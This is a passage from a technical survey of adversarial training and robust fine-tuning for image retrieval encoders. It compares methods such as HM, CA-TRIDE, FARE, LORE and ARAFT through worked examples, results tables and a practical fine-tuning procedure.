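| −0.1 | 0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Gradual schedule | Varies | 38.0 | 32.4 |

At a target of 0, the loss equals that of a collapsed encoder, and any overshoot raises it further, which favors collapse. The robustness at a target of −0.2 is more surprising, because a triplet that stops exactly there has zero loss and the encoder learns nothing from it. The robustness must come from overshoot, since the last PGD step usually carries the triplet past its target.

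The gradual schedule sets the target from the loss $\ell$ of the previous training step. With the published settings, the formula reduces to

$$H_{\text{target}}=-\min(0.2,\ \ell).$$

Early in training the loss is large, so the attack is weak and the encoder can learn to tell clean images apart. As the loss falls, the attack becomes stronger.

Suppose the positive is at distance 0.70 from the anchor and the negative at 0.88, and the previous loss was 0.12:

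1. The hardness is 0.70 − 0.88 = −0.18 and the clean loss is 0.02. The target is −0.12.
2. The first PGD step moves the distances to 0.710 and 0.865, for a hardness of −0.155.
3. The second moves them to 0.720 and 0.850, for a hardness of −0.130.
4. The third moves them to 0.735 and 0.840. The hardness is now −0.105, past the target, so PGD stops with five of its eight steps unused.
5. The encoder trains on the perturbed triplet, whose loss of 0.095 is nearly five times the clean loss.

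If the previous loss had been 0.2 or more, the target would have been −0.2, and the triplet would have stayed clean because it was already harder than that. If the previous loss had been 0.05, PGD would have continued until the triplet's hardness reached −0.05.

In practice, the loss settled around 0.1, so the attack rarely reached the upper half of the range. Zhou and Patel attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, but the formula also contributes. If every triplet reached its target, a loss of $\ell$ would be followed by one of $0.2-\ell$, and the two average 0.1. The schedule therefore ends up close to a fixed target of −0.1. With 32 steps, its clean R@1 was slightly higher than the fixed target's (36.5 against 34.7), but its ERS was about a point lower (35.9 against 37.0).

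Zhou and Patel also add an intra-class term, because some attacks reorder images within one class:

$$L_{\text{intra}}=\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(a,\,a+r_a)-d(a,p)\big).$$

This term penalises the encoder when the perturbed anchor ends up farther from the clean anchor than the positive is. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a positive 0.70 from the clean anchor, an anchor that moves by 0.90 adds 0.10 to the loss. With eight steps, the term raised ERS on CARS from 42.4 to 47.9 and lowered clean R@1 by 1.5 points. It added only 1.1 points of ERS on CUB and none on SOP, where $\lambda$ was much smaller (0.05). According to the paper, the term also increases the tendency to collapse, since embeddings of unrelated images become more alike.

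### Perturbing the anchor and the candidates in turn

Tian and colleagues object that HM moves all three embeddings at once, so each moves too little. If the embeddings lie on a line with the anchor in the middle, HM can raise the hardness by 0.4 by moving each one just 0.1, because moving the anchor changes both distances. If only the anchor moves, it has to move 0.2, and if only the positive and the negative move, each has to move 0.2. Training on larger shifts should teach the encoder to resist them.

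CA-TRIDE uses PGD to perturb the positives and negatives in one batch and only the anchors in the next. This alternating attack is stronger, and it causes collapse without a stopping rule. Clean R@1 on CUB was then 0.8, compared with 7.8 when PGD perturbed only the anchors and 4.4 when it perturbed only the positives and negatives, also without a stopping rule.

The stopping rule uses a collapse signal, which resembles hardness but gives more weight to nearby images:

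$$C=d_w(a,p)-d_w(a,n),\qquad w_i=e^{-\lambda(d_i-d_{\min})}.$$

Here $d_w$ is a weighted average distance over the pairs in a batch, $d_i$ is the distance of one pair, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance among pairs of that kind. Suppose the positives in a small batch are at 0.5 and 0.7 and the negatives are at 0.3 and 1.3, so one negative is closer than either positive. The plain averages are 0.6 and 0.8, which give a hardness of −0.2 and make the batch look safe. With $\lambda=10$, the weighted averages are 0.52 and 0.30, so $C$ is +0.22, which indicates a risk of collapse.

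When PGD perturbs candidates, it stops once $C$ reaches zero. When Tian and colleagues used plain hardness as the signal instead, the encoder collapsed.

In anchor batches, an additional attack term pushes each anchor towards the closer half of the negatives and away from its clean position. The encoder is also trained with an extra triplet loss on the closer halves of the positives and negatives. These additions account for CA-TRIDE's lead over HM on CUB. Without them, CA-TRIDE reached a clean R@1 of 32.7 and an ERS of 33.3, below HM's 34.9 and 36.0. Adding the attack term raised ERS to 38.4, and then adding the extra loss raised it to 38.6.

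CA-TRIDE needs a suitable $\lambda$ for each dataset. Tian and colleagues used 10 on CUB, 9.5 on CARS and 2 on SOP. Training CA-TRIDE on CUB took 470 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 550 for HM.

### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives clean R@1 followed by ERS for ResNet-18 encoders trained and attacked at 8/255. The CA-TRIDE figures come from Tian and colleagues and the rest from Zhou and Patel. Training steps are PGD steps per batch. Training with eight steps takes about nine times as much computation as usual, and training with 32 steps takes about 33 times as much.

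| Defence | Training steps | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
| EST | 8 | 37.1 / 7.9 | 57.1 / 4.4 | 52.7 / 19.0 |
| EST | 32 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 46.0 / 31.7 |
| ACT | 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 46.8 / 39.8 | 45.3 / 49.5 |
| ACT | 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 50.8 |
| HM, gradual | 8 | 38.0 / 32.4 | 63.2 / 42.4 | 49.0 / 61.7 |
| HM, gradual | 32 | 36.5 / 35.9 | 62.3 / 44.9 | 47.7 / 61.8 |
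| HM, gradual, intra-class term | 8 | 37.2 / 33.5 | 61.7 / 47.9 | 48.3 / 61.2 |
| HM, gradual, intra-class term | 32 | 34.9 / 36.0 | 60.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 61.6 |
| CA-TRIDE | 16 | 34.9 / 38.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 |

CA-TRIDE lowers clean R@1 on CUB by 19 points, assuming the undefended encoder scores 53.9. Tian and colleagues print 58.9 for that encoder, which is probably a misprint. With their printed figure, the drop would be 24 points.

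CA-TRIDE's advantage looks smaller against HM with fewer steps. Tian and colleagues compare it with 32-step HM, but on CARS, eight-step HM with the intra-class term has a higher clean R@1 and a slightly higher ERS than the 32-step version. Zhou and Patel suspect that the additional steps make the encoder overfit to its training attacks.

ERS averages very different attacks, though, and shrunken embeddings can raise it. CA-TRIDE's lead on CARS is clearer in attacked R@1. Its lowest R@1 across the embedding-shift, learning-to-misrank and greedy top-1 misranking attacks is 36.9, compared with 31.2 for eight-step HM with the intra-class term. On SOP the two are closer, at 39.8 and 38.3.

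### Why CARS seems to lose almost nothing

On CARS, HM keeps clean R@1 within about two points of the undefended encoder's, and in one case raises it. On CUB and SOP, ACT, HM and CA-TRIDE lower clean R@1 by about 14 to 26 points.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of triplets. The undefended encoder and the ACT encoders in the table trained on random triplets, but HM trained on Softhard ones. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that their high clean R@1 stems largely from this choice. On CUB, switching ACT from random to Softhard triplets at eight steps raised clean R@1 from 30.6 to 42.8, while ERS fell from 31.3 to 18.7. The 12-point gain in R@1 recovers only part of the 23 points that ACT loses on CUB with random triplets. A similar gain on CARS would cancel most of the 16 points that it loses there.

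Mean average precision also shows that the baseline is a poor match for the defended encoder. On CARS, the undefended encoder scores 23.8 and the eight-step HM encoder scores 36.8. A defence would be unlikely to improve clean ranking that much. On CUB, Softhard triplets alone raised an undefended encoder's score from 26.1 to 35.8.

It is still unclear how much HM lowers R@1 on CARS. Tian and colleagues list an undefended CARS encoder with a mean average precision of 36.6 and an R@1 of 63.2. If that encoder was trained on Softhard triplets, HM lowers R@1 by at most three points, and CARS is an easier dataset to defend. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by training the undefended encoder with the same sampling method as the defended one. The papers also don't explain why HM helps less on SOP, where it raises clean R@1 by only 3.7 points over ACT at eight steps.

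### A lighter attack on positives only

Panum and colleagues keep training stable by perturbing only the positives. Moving a positive by $s$ raises the hardness by at most $s$, compared with $4s$ when all three images move that far. They also use an attack that needs less computation, taking a single gradient step from a random starting point, and they stop training early.

The training reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. With the contrastive loss, R@1 fell by 0.9 points on CUB, 1.9 on CARS and 5.1 on SOP. With the triplet loss, it fell by 5.9, 2.1 and 5.6. On the phishing screenshots, R@1 under attack was 56.7 with the contrastive loss, compared with 42.8 for VisualPhishNet, an earlier detector that was also meant to be robust.

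These results do not show that the method beats HM or CA-TRIDE. The budget was 0.01, less than a third of 8/255, and the test attack took five steps instead of 32. The attack only pushed the query away from its nearest positive, not towards a wrong candidate. The encoders were ResNet-50s, which are larger than those used for HM and CA-TRIDE. When Zhou and colleagues tried single-step training with ACT on CUB at 8/255, it got an ERS of 18.9, much worse than the 33.9 from 32-step training.

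### Separate batch normalisation

Zhou and Patel found that adding clean triplets to the training raised clean R@1 for both ACT and HM but drastically reduced robustness.

One possible reason is batch normalisation, which many networks use to rescale each layer's outputs by their mean and variance. Clean and perturbed images can have different means and variances, so a single set of statistics may suit neither. A technique from image classification keeps a separate set for each kind of image, while both kinds share all the other weights. Developers can do the same when training an encoder with a metric loss.

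Once the encoder is in use, a service cannot tell which uploads an attacker has perturbed, so it has to use one set of statistics for every image. The clean set suits ordinary searches, but the encoder never learned to handle perturbed images with it. A robustness test has to use the same set as the service, because switching sets for attacked queries would give an unrealistically good score. The technique also does not apply to vision transformers such as DINOv2, which normalise each image separately and keep no batch statistics.

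### Adversarial training for hashing models

A hashing model can train against a reference code $h_c$ that represents the image's class. PGD first moves the image's outputs away from this code, and the model then learns to bring them back:

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[L_{\text{hash}}(x)+\mu\max_{r}\Big(-\tfrac1K\,h_c^\top\tanh f(x+r)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $L_{\text{hash}}$ is the model's usual loss on the clean image, $K$ is the number of bits and $\mu$ sets the weight of the attack. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* combines the attack and the training in one min-max problem of this kind.

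Collapse is less of a risk here than with triplets because the reference codes differ between classes, so a model that gives every image the same code does badly on most of them. Training also pushes outputs away from zero, where a small perturbation would flip a bit. An output of 2 has to change much more than an output of 0.1 to become negative.

If the reference code lies far from the codes of real images in its class, PGD pushes in an unhelpful direction and the model trains on weak attacks. Hashing benchmarks commonly use the same classes for training and testing, unlike CUB, CARS and SOP, so a good result on a hashing benchmark is weak evidence that a method will work for a shop that adds new kinds of products after training.

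### Ensembles for clustering

Ke proposes Ensemble Adversarial Training for systems that cluster unlabelled images. The method splits the training data into $N$ parts and trains each encoder on a different combination of $N-1$ parts, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool all the encoders. During training, each encoder also receives information about the robustness of the whole ensemble.

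The tests used the Proxy Anchor loss on CUB, CARS and In-Shop. The ensemble did much better than defences adapted from classification and lost little accuracy on clean images. Those defences included ordinary adversarial training, training on blends of two images, and TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed images.

Ke rules out the existing metric-learning defences because they need labelled examples, which a clustering system lacks. The system does lack labels when it runs, but the triplet defences and the Proxy Anchor loss need them only during training. Developers could therefore cluster the embeddings of an encoder trained with HM, so a comparison with HM or CA-TRIDE would be fairer.

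An ensemble of three encoders needs three passes for every image and usually three stored vectors. An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients through all three encoders at once, so a test should attack the whole ensemble rather than one member.

### Small networks

Most tests of these defences used ResNet-18 or similarly small networks. All results for HM and CA-TRIDE come from ResNet-18, and Ke used MobileNet-V2 and BN-Inception.

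Zhou and colleagues also tested ACT on CUB with other networks. ResNet-50 reached a clean R@1 of 31.7 and an ERS of 36.2, compared with 27.5 and 33.9 for ResNet-18. They conclude that a larger network helps, but ACT still lowered ResNet-50's clean R@1 by about 22 points. Size was not the only factor, since MnasNet, which they describe as having less capacity than ResNet-18, reached an ERS of 36.3, though its clean R@1 was only 23.3.

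## Making a pretrained encoder robust

Most current retrieval systems start from a large public encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2. Its accuracy comes from pretraining on far more images than a shop or a robot maker could collect, and adversarial training on one narrow dataset can destroy much of that accuracy. The aim is to fine-tune the encoder on perturbed images while keeping its embeddings of clean images useful. This takes little computation compared with pretraining. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per batch, which they estimated took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

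### TeCoA: training against class names

CLIP matches pictures with captions through an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$. To classify a picture, software encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) traces robust fine-tuning of CLIP back to TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, which uses this classification task with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For a picture $x$ of class $y$, with $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$, the loss is

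$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x+r),\,g(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+r),\,g(t_k))}}.$$

PGD searches for the perturbation $r$ that makes the correct sentence least likely, and the image encoder then learns to match the perturbed image to that sentence.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two weaknesses in the loss. First, it involves only the ImageNet sentences, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. This is serious for a shop, because nothing in the loss keeps the embeddings of two different armchairs apart if both belong to the same class. Second, cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, which can change arbitrarily during training. This harms chatbots that read the raw embedding, but not a retrieval system that scales every embedding to length 1.

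TeCoA also needs a text encoder, so developers cannot apply it directly to DINOv2.

### FARE: staying near the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues propose FARE, which needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+r)-f_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

The robust encoder should give the perturbed image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Because $r=0$ is an allowed perturbation, a small loss also means that the clean image's embedding has hardly changed.

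The loss can be used to estimate whether a query's top result will survive an attack. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and the gallery still holds vectors from the original encoder. If a query's loss is 0.04, the strongest perturbation that PGD found moves its embedding 0.2 from its original position. By the half-gap rule, the top result survives that perturbation if the nearest wrong candidate is more than 0.4 farther away than the nearest right one. PGD may have missed a stronger perturbation, so this is only an estimate.

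FARE is designed to let developers replace the encoder without retraining the software that depends on it. A retrieval system could then encode new queries with the robust encoder and keep its old gallery vectors. But a gallery picture that an attacker had perturbed against the old encoder would keep its displaced vector, so an operator worried about such pictures should re-encode the whole gallery.

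The perturbation size used in training sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues found that training at 2/255 kept clean performance close to the original and gave some resistance to attacks at 4/255. In their tests on chatbots, only encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted attacks designed to make the model give a chosen answer.

Several later methods match more than the embedding. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT matches the original model's predictions, and AdvFLYP matches both predictions and embeddings. The paper's own method uses the text encoder's responses to set how far each picture's embedding may drift. All of these methods depend on text, so FARE is simpler for a service that only compares pictures.

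### LORE: limiting the drift of clean embeddings

Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy under FARE drops sharply early in training, especially with large perturbation budgets. An obvious remedy is to add a penalty $\lambda\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2$ with a fixed weight, but they found that this gained robustness only at a high price in clean accuracy. LORE instead minimises FARE's loss subject to a limit on each clean picture:

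$$\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2\le\rho\,\lVert f_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

To enforce the limit, training uses the loss

$$\lVert f(x+r)-f_0(x)\rVert^2+\lambda(x)\Big(\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert^2-\rho\lVert f_0(x)\rVert^2\Big),$$

where a small second network computes the weight $\lambda(x)$ from the picture's original embedding. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images, the encoder takes five training steps, and the second network takes one. That step raises the weight for pictures that exceed the limit and lowers it for those within it.

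Khodabandeh and colleagues often set the limit at $\rho=0.1$, which still lets an embedding of length 1 move by up to 0.32. They prove that its cosine similarity to any fixed vector then changes by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$, or 0.63, but a much smaller change could reorder images with similar scores. Retrieval can still work well if the embeddings of similar pictures move together, but a developer has to measure whether they do.

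They tested LORE on classification. The first two rows below give a CLIP encoder's average accuracy over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The others give ImageNet accuracy for two sizes of DINOv2.

| Encoder and training budget | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, attacked at 4/255 | LORE, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 18.2 | 22.5 |
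| DINOv2 ViT-S/14, 4/255 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, 8/255 | 69.4 | 80.5 | 44.1 | 48.5 |

LORE's advantage in clean accuracy is consistent and grows with the training budget. Its advantage under attack is smaller and disappears for the small DINOv2.

The undefended CLIP encoder averaged 64.0 on the 13 datasets, so even LORE lost 14 points at 4/255. Accuracy fell only from 84.1 to 80.3 on Caltech101, which has broad categories, but from 59.6 to 40.1 on a dataset of car models. A shop that must tell similar products apart should expect a loss closer to the one on car models.

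### Robust CLIP in image-to-image retrieval

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested robust encoders directly on retrieval. They fine-tuned CLIP with TeCoA and FARE, and DINO with FARE, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They evaluated landmark retrieval on the revised Oxford and Paris benchmarks, which have 70 queries each and galleries of about 5,000 and 6,300 images. The embedding-shift attack ran for 100 steps with the same budget. The table gives mean average precision at medium difficulty, first without the attack and then with it.

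| Encoder | Fine-tuning | Oxford | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | None | 44.7 / 0.9 | 74.6 / 2.4 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 34.1 / 32.1 | 58.8 / 57.4 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 42.2 / 33.4 | 64.1 / 58.6 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | None | 47.2 / 1.0 | 74.3 / 2.8 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | FARE | 37.0 / 29.2 | 59.7 / 55.9 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | None | 36.6 / 1.0 | 63.5 / 4.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | FARE | 33.0 / 30.6 | 57.5 / 54.0 |

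With the ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, FARE scores 5 to 8 points higher than TeCoA on clean images and slightly higher under attack. Croce and colleagues describe FARE's drop in performance on clean images as small, which is fair for the ConvNeXt on Oxford but not on Paris, where it lost 10.5 points, or for the vision transformer, which lost 10 to 15. An attack aimed at the ranking might lower scores more than one that shifts the embedding, so the scores under attack are best read as upper limits.

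Croce and colleagues also built a filter for explicit images that gives each upload the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 labelled images. Without seeing the labelled set, the attacker perturbed explicit images by up to 8/255 to make them resemble 16 safe ones. With the original ConvNeXt, the filter's detection rate fell from 91.6% to 4.2%. With FARE it fell from 92.2% to 75.0%, and with TeCoA from 79.0% to 70.4%.

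In a similar test, the FARE encoder still recognised 92.4% of perturbed gun pictures, compared with 9.9% for the original encoder. This result probably overstates FARE's robustness, because the pictures came from the ImageNet training set, which Croce and colleagues had also used for fine-tuning.

The methods ranked differently when the task was to predict which of two pictures people find more similar to a third. Robust fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on this task from 87.2% to 90.6% with FARE and to 92.3% with TeCoA. But further fine-tuning on those human judgements lowered the FARE encoder's clean score on Oxford from 42.2 to 34.6. Developers therefore need to choose a method by its results on their own kind of search, because the method that does better on a closely related similarity task can do worse on theirs.

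### Models that embed pictures and text together

Some newer embedding models encode an image and a text together as one vector. FuseLIP does this with an image tokenizer, a network that turns the image into a sequence of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A small perturbation to the image can change which entry is nearest, so the rest of the model receives the wrong one.

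In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the encoder of FuseLIP's tokenizer for one pass over ImageNet, using FARE's loss summed over the sequence. They then attacked the whole model on OI-Crop and OI-Pos, two retrieval tasks that combine images with text. The table gives the percentage of correct results on each task.

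| Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 / 69.2 | 7.4 / 5.4 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| 4/255 | 66.2 / 67.2 | 50.6 / 46.0 | 26.0 / 24.6 |
| 8/255 | 62.0 / 64.8 | 48.8 / 51.2 | 35.8 / 35.6 |
| 16/255 | 50.0 / 59.4 | 47.2 / 48.8 | 35.8 / 39.2 |

Training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 protected against attacks at 4/255 much better than training at 4/255 did, but lowered clean performance by a further two to four points. Doubling the training budget again, to 16/255, reduced clean performance much more and added little robustness. The best training budget can therefore be larger than the attack a developer expects, so trying two or three budgets is worthwhile.

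Another option is to start from an encoder that was pretrained adversarially. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared robust encoders inside assistants that caption pictures and answer questions about them. Encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining gave the best overall balance, with clean performance close to ordinary CLIP's. The comparison did not cover retrieval, but where such an encoder is available, it is worth testing alongside a fine-tuned one.

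### Adding the ranking to the loss

None of these losses refers to a ranking. Kira and colleagues combined FARE's idea with a ranking loss in anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning, or ARAFT, to protect the place-recognition models SuperVLAD and BoQ. The loss has three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_{\text{rank}}L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda_{\text{anc}}\lVert f(x')-f_0(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the multi-similarity loss on clean images, which the models were originally trained with. The second penalises wrong places that rank above a right one for a perturbed query $x'$. The third, the anchor, is FARE's loss. Both weights are 1.

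A training step runs as follows:

1. Take 20 places with four pictures each, and use the first picture of each place as the query.
2. Find the hardest positive $p^+$, the picture of the same place whose embedding is farthest from the query's, and the five nearest pictures of other places.
3. Perturb the query with five steps of rank-PGD, counting only the hardest positive as correct.
4. Compute the three terms and update all of the encoder's weights.

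The rank loss starts from a smoothed rank of the hardest positive among the five wrong pictures,

$$\tilde r=1+\sum_{n}\sigma\!\left(\frac{d(x',p^+)-d(x',n)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau=0.05$. A wrong picture much closer than the positive adds nearly 1, and one much farther away adds nearly 0. The loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}}=4\tau^2\log\!\Big(1+e^{(\tilde r-1.5)/\tau}\Big),$$

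so it is close to zero while the smoothed rank is well below 1.5 and rises steadily above that.

Suppose the positive is at distance 0.60 from the perturbed query and the wrong pictures are at 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The smoothed rank is 1.87 and the loss 0.074. If training brings the positive to 0.50, the smoothed rank falls to 1.29 and the loss to 0.0001.

Training on the hardest positive lets more queries contribute than training on the closest positive. Protecting the closest positive would be sufficient for a search to succeed, because only one correct picture has to come first. But the loss for the closest positive falls to almost zero once that picture is safe, and most queries then stop contributing to the encoder's training.

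### Raising the budget and watching for collapse

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that an ordinary encoder can transfer poorly under adversarial fine-tuning because it adapts to the new task late, and that scheduling the perturbation budget reduces the problem. Kira and colleagues follow this advice by training without attacks for the first epoch, then raising the budget linearly from 0.4/255 to 4/255 over the next five.

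To detect collapse, they compare the ten nearest neighbours of each of 256 fixed validation images under the original and current encoders. Training stops if the two lists share fewer than 1.5 neighbours on average (15%). This check is a last resort, since an encoder could lose most of its original neighbours without triggering it.

### Choosing a checkpoint under a fixed clean cost

Clean accuracy and robustness both change during training, so a developer has to decide which saved version, or checkpoint, to use. Kira and colleagues set their selection rule before their experiments. Every three epochs, they measured clean R@1 and attacked R@1 on 2,000 validation queries from Copenhagen and San Francisco. They averaged the attacked results at 2/255 and 4/255 and kept the checkpoint with the highest average among those that lost at most five points of clean R@1. If no checkpoint qualified,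 they kept the original model.

The table compares ARAFT with plain adversarial training that used the same attack, hardest positive, schedule and clean loss, but replaced the smoothed rank loss with a hinge loss and had no anchor. It shows the best average attacked R@1 on the validation set for each limit on the drop in clean performance.

| Clean cost allowed | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, plain | BoQ, ARAFT |
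|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | No checkpoint | 47.3 | No checkpoint | 55.3 |
| 10 points | 21.7 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| No limit | 56.1 | 47.3 | 58.3 | 55.3 |

ARAFT's figures stay the same because its most robust checkpoints lost 4.6 and 4.7 points of clean performance, within the five-point limit. Plain training overtook them only after losing 14.3 points on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ.

After three epochs, before the perturbation budget had reached half its full size, plain training had already lost 9.5 and 6.9 points, while ARAFT had lost 2.2 and 1.4. Any arrangement of embeddings that puts the right picture first satisfies a ranking loss, even if it disrupts neighbourhoods learned in pretraining. The anchor rules out most of those arrangements.

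### Test results and the cost of unfamiliar conditions

Kira and colleagues then attacked the chosen checkpoints on four test sets with 100 steps. Each cell gives R@1 for SuperVLAD and then BoQ.

| Test set | Clean, original | Clean, ARAFT | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSLS | 68.9 / 74.5 | 59.4 / 65.1 | 38.0 / 45.5 | 14.8 / 21.7 |
| Pitts30k | 92.3 / 93.7 | 90.7 / 91.3 | 76.4 / 78.8 | 50.1 / 54.0 |
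| SPED | 90.0 / 92.6 | 68.9 / 69.0 | 45.1 / 47.5 | 22.4 / 23.6 |
| Nordland | 85.7 / 90.7 | 68.7 / 71.9 | 24.7 / 27.6 | 3.7 / 4.9 |

The original models scored essentially zero under these attacks, so the gain is large. The loss on clean images stayed within the five-point limit on Pitts30k but not on the other datasets. On MSLS, which comes from the same collection as the validation pictures but covers different cities, both models lost 9.4 points. On SPED and Nordland, where season and lighting differ strongly from the training data, the loss was 17 to 24 points.

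Fine-tuning itself explains part of the loss. Kira and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of SuperVLAD on the same data without attacks, and it lost 2.8 points on MSLS, 1.8 on SPED and 6.5 on Nordland. Training on attacks accounts for the remaining 19 points on SPED and 10.5 on Nordland.

If any drop in clean R@1 is acceptable, plain adversarial training is the stronger defence against larger perturbations. On average over the four test sets, its most robust checkpoints were within three points of ARAFT at 2/255, and at 4/255 they led by 9.2 points on SuperVLAD and 5.6 on BoQ. At 8/255, ARAFT's R@1 was at most 6.4 on any test set, while plain adversarial training reached up to 31.0. ARAFT was ahead on clean images and at 1/255 on every test set for both models.

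Plain training's clean R@1 was 10 to 11 points lower on average, and that loss affects every search. If all queries matter equally, plain training gives more correct results than ARAFT only when attackers perturb more than about half of SuperVLAD's queries, or two thirds of BoQ's, at 4/255. A robot operator might still prefer it if a mistake under attack does far more harm than an ordinary one.

### What each part of ARAFT contributes

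Kira and colleagues changed one component at a time on SuperVLAD:

- Protecting the closest positive instead of the hardest lowered the average attacked R@1 on the validation set from 47.3 to 42.1. At 4/255 the hardest positive was better on all four test sets, by 1.3 to 7.2 points.
- Removing the anchor left no checkpoint within the five-point limit. The most robust one, trained with the closest positive, scored 50.8 under attack at a clean cost of 11.1 points.
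- Doubling the anchor's weight lowered the clean cost from 4.6 to 3.7 points and attacked R@1 to 44.3.
- Freezing the first four or eight blocks of DINOv2 left attacked R@1 near zero in short trials, compared with 35.4 when every layer could change.
- Adding two attacks designed around human perception to the training reduced attacked R@1 from 35.4 to 6.3 in the same kind of trial.

The anchor and the hardest positive clearly matter. The smoothed rank loss may not, since a simple hinge did just as well with the closest positive. Kira and colleagues did not try a hinge with the hardest positive. They also did not train with only the clean loss and the anchor, so it is unclear how much the ranking term adds to FARE, and a developer could reasonably start with the simpler version.

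### A procedure for fine-tuning

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Before training, fix the perturbation budget, the largest acceptable clean cost and the validation pictures. Include every condition the service will meet, such as night scenes or new kinds of product, and apply the limit to each one separately.
2. Measure the original encoder, and fine-tune one copy without attacks to see what fine-tuning costs on its own.
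3. Choose the loss. FARE works without labels, and LORE is worth trying if clean accuracy drops early. With labels, add the encoder's usual metric loss, then test whether a ranking term on the hardest positive helps.
4. Train all layers at a low learning rate. Kira and colleagues used $10^{-5}$. Start with a clean epoch and raise the perturbation budget gradually.
5. Every few epochs, save a checkpoint and record its clean R@1, its attacked R@1 at two or more budgets and its neighbour overlap with the original encoder.
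6. Keep the most robust checkpoint within the clean-cost limit. If there is none, change the training and leave the limit alone, because a limit raised after seeing the results no longer limits anything.
7. Encode the gallery again with the chosen checkpoint and run the final tests on pictures that played no part in training or selection, using more attack steps than in training.

Several problems show up early enough to save a long run:

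| Warning sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean R@1 falls by seven points or more in the first few epochs | No anchor, or a budget that rises too fast | Add the anchor, or slow the rise |
| Attacked R@1 stays near zero after the budget reaches full size | Frozen layers, or a badly chosen anchor weight | Train every layer, then try weights around 1 |
| Neighbour overlap keeps falling | The encoder is abandoning its original neighbourhoods or collapsing | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |
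| The unattacked copy also loses accuracy | The training pictures are too unlike the service's | Change the data before changing the defence |
| Clean cost is small on most validation pictures but large in one condition | Training did not cover that condition | Add pictures from it |

For the last problem, Kira and colleagues suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled pictures from the unfamiliar condition. This would take little work because the original encoder supplies the target for each picture, but they have not tested it.

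## Obtaining a guarantee

Adversarial training makes known attacks less effective, but a stronger attack may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack can change a result with a perturbation below a stated size. Certificates exist for image retrieval, but on photographs they cover only perturbations far smaller than those in the usual attack tests.

### What the proof has to show

A certificate can guarantee that the same picture stays on top, or only that the top result stays correct. Suppose a gallery holds two photos of the right armchair, at distances 0.50 and 0.52 from the query, and the nearest photo of a different chair is at 0.80. A tiny perturbation could swap the first two photos, but the top result would still be correct, so the second guarantee can hold for much larger perturbations than the first.

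A tester needs labels to certify that a query's result is correct. A service can certify without labels that small changes to an upload won't alter its top result, even if an attacker has already perturbed the upload. If no change smaller than 0.1 would alter the upload's top result, and the attacker changed the original by less than 0.1, then the original would have given the same top result.

Certified R@1 at radius $\rho$ is the percentage of queries that have a correct top result and a certified radius larger than $\rho$. *LiST* (2026), a paper on robust classifiers, explains that true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. So if certified R@1 is 5% and R@1 under attack is 20%, true robust R@1 could be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

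### From slope and gap to a safe radius

Suppose the encoder's slope is at most $L$, so that

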